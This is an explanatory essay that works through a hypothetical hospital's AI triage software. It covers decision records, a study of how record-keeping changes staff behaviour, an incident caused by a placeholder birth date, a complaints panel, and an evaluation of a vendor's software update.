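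Such entries can become a formality, like the grievance procedures that impressed American judges. A hospital might choose the cheapest interpretation and then invent alternatives to reject. Dating the entry and attaching the raw results makes this harder to hide. The auditors should also visit the department at night to see whether nurses really rank patients first.

Few decisions need this much detail. The hospital could reserve full entries for choices that could cause serious harm or would be expensive to reverse, and record the rest in a sentence or two. A management system like the one ISO/IEC 42001 describes would give these entries an owner and a review date.

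### When record-keeping changes the work

After the launch, nurses have to choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrule one of the software's rankings. In the first month they overrule 12 per cent of them. The department then includes these figures in staff appraisals, and within three months the rate drops to 5 per cent. Perhaps the nurses have learned that disagreeing with the software causes trouble, but a manager might conclude that the software has improved.

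Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, study this kind of effect. They build on the work of Philip Agre, who described in the 1990s how organisations rearrange human activities so that computers can track them. The process has five phases, and the hospital has gone through all of them:

- **Analysis:** it divided triage into trackable units, such as a ranking and a correction.
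- **Articulation:** it defined how these units may follow one another.
- **Imposition:** it made nurses follow that sequence.
- **Instrumentation:** it built the menu and the log, and the nurses adjusted their behaviour to them.
- **Elaboration:** managers analysed the results and used them in appraisals.

"Accountability capture" is this process when its purpose is to hold someone to account. It determines what an overseer can see later. If a nurse doubts the ranking but accepts it, or quietly asks a doctor to look at a patient, the log contains no record of the doubt or the request.

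Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with or manage algorithmic systems. Eighty-seven said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some said their colleagues had become more careful or more serious about documentation.

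The survey also found less welcome effects. Twenty-three people said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that staff had changed information in bulk to meet their targets, then changed it back after the audit. Forty-seven said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". Yet only 18 were concerned that someone might reuse the records for other purposes.

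The survey's figures are rough because the researchers recruited people through an online platform, most had no more than five years of experience, and they reported on their own workplaces. The survey shows that evasion happens in a variety of workplaces, but not how often it happens in hospitals. Nobody compared organisations before and after they introduced records, so the survey also doesn't show whether better records would prevent evasion.

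The hospital needs the log to investigate mistakes, but it could ban the use of corrections in appraisals, in line with Chappidi and colleagues' recommendation to limit the use of such records to monitor workers. Doctors could also re-examine 200 random cases each month without seeing who handled them. If nurses corrected fewer rankings but the software made as many mistakes as before, the hospital would know that the log was misleading. The ban depends on managers obeying it, so staff representatives should be able to check who has opened the records.

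### A patient's daughter complains

One evening an ambulance brings in a confused woman without identity papers. To open a file for her, a registration clerk enters a placeholder birth date, 1 January 1980. She is 84. The software, which should not rank anyone over 80, treats her as a younger patient with a mild fever and puts her near the end of the queue. The nurse had ranked her as urgent but accepts the software's ranking. Five hours later the woman is in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

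Her daughter complains. She learned from a notice in the waiting room that software was involved and whom to ask about it. Many relatives wouldn't read the notice, so the hospital also checks every case in which a patient the software ranked low later needed intensive care.

The hospital first preserves the logs. It then searches for other patients in danger and finds 37 more people with the same placeholder date, two of whom had needed urgent care and waited too long. The medical director stops the software from ranking anyone whose age is uncertain. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the hospital must also report a serious incident to the vendor and the authority.

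The investigators need only an afternoon to reconstruct what happened because the log records the birth date the software received. If it recorded only the final ranking, they might blame the model or the nurse. They also see that the assurance case relied on an unstated assumption that the date of birth was correct.

The log can't show whether the hospital acted reasonably. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examines, in software engineering, the difference between tracing a decision and justifying it. It notes that some technical definitions of traceability already partly cover justification. One concerns how far each part of a product "establishes its reason for existing". But the records don't show whether that reason was good enough. The daughter can therefore ask why nobody tested the age limit with a false date and why an experienced nurse gave up her own correct judgement,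 and the people who made those decisions have to answer.

They answer to a complaints panel of three, two of whom don't work for the hospital. The panel can suspend the software, order a repair and award limited compensation without making the family prove which company was at fault. The hospital may recover the money from the vendor later. The daughter gets a written explanation, an apology and an offer of compensation, and she keeps the right to sue.

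Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists harms and redress among the ten components of an impact assessment, so the hospital should have planned this panel before the purchase. The panel is not fully independent because the hospital pays for it and wrote its rules. An organisation can make itself easier to hold to account, but it can't replace a court or regulator outside its control.

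### The vendor releases an update

Some months later the vendor offers version 4, which it says is much better for older patients. The auditors run it on the 400 urgent cases from the original test. They have never given these cases to the vendor, so the vendor could not have trained version 4 on them.

| Urgent patients found | 80 or under (340) | Over 80 (60) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 301 | 51 | 352 |
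| Version 3 for everyone | 323 | 45 | 368 |
| Version 4 for everyone | 306 | 54 | 360 |
| Present arrangement: version 3 up to age 80, nurses above | 323 | 51 | 374 |

The vendor's claim is true, and version 4 also passes the original test, because it finds at least as many urgent patients as the nurses in both age groups. But switching to it for everyone would find 14 fewer urgent patients than the present arrangement does, though the real difference may be smaller because nurses correct some of the software's mistakes. The original test suited the launch but not the update, because the hospital is no longer choosing between software and nurses alone.

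Using version 4 only for patients over 80 and version 3 for the rest would find 377, three more than now. The medical director decides the gain is too small to justify running two versions in a busy department. She keeps version 3, records her reasons and asks the vendor why version 4 misses more of the younger patients. Nurses or the outside reviewer can ask her to reconsider. The contract obliges the vendor to support version 3 for another year, after which she may have less choice.

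Version 4 also includes a feature that summarises each patient's notes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that such tools are already common, based on a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals. The hospital's tests measured how well the software ranks patients, so they don't show whether a summary might leave out an allergy. The feature needs its own impact assessment and tests. Even if the hospital installed version 4, the medical director would keep the feature switched off until the auditors had finished both.
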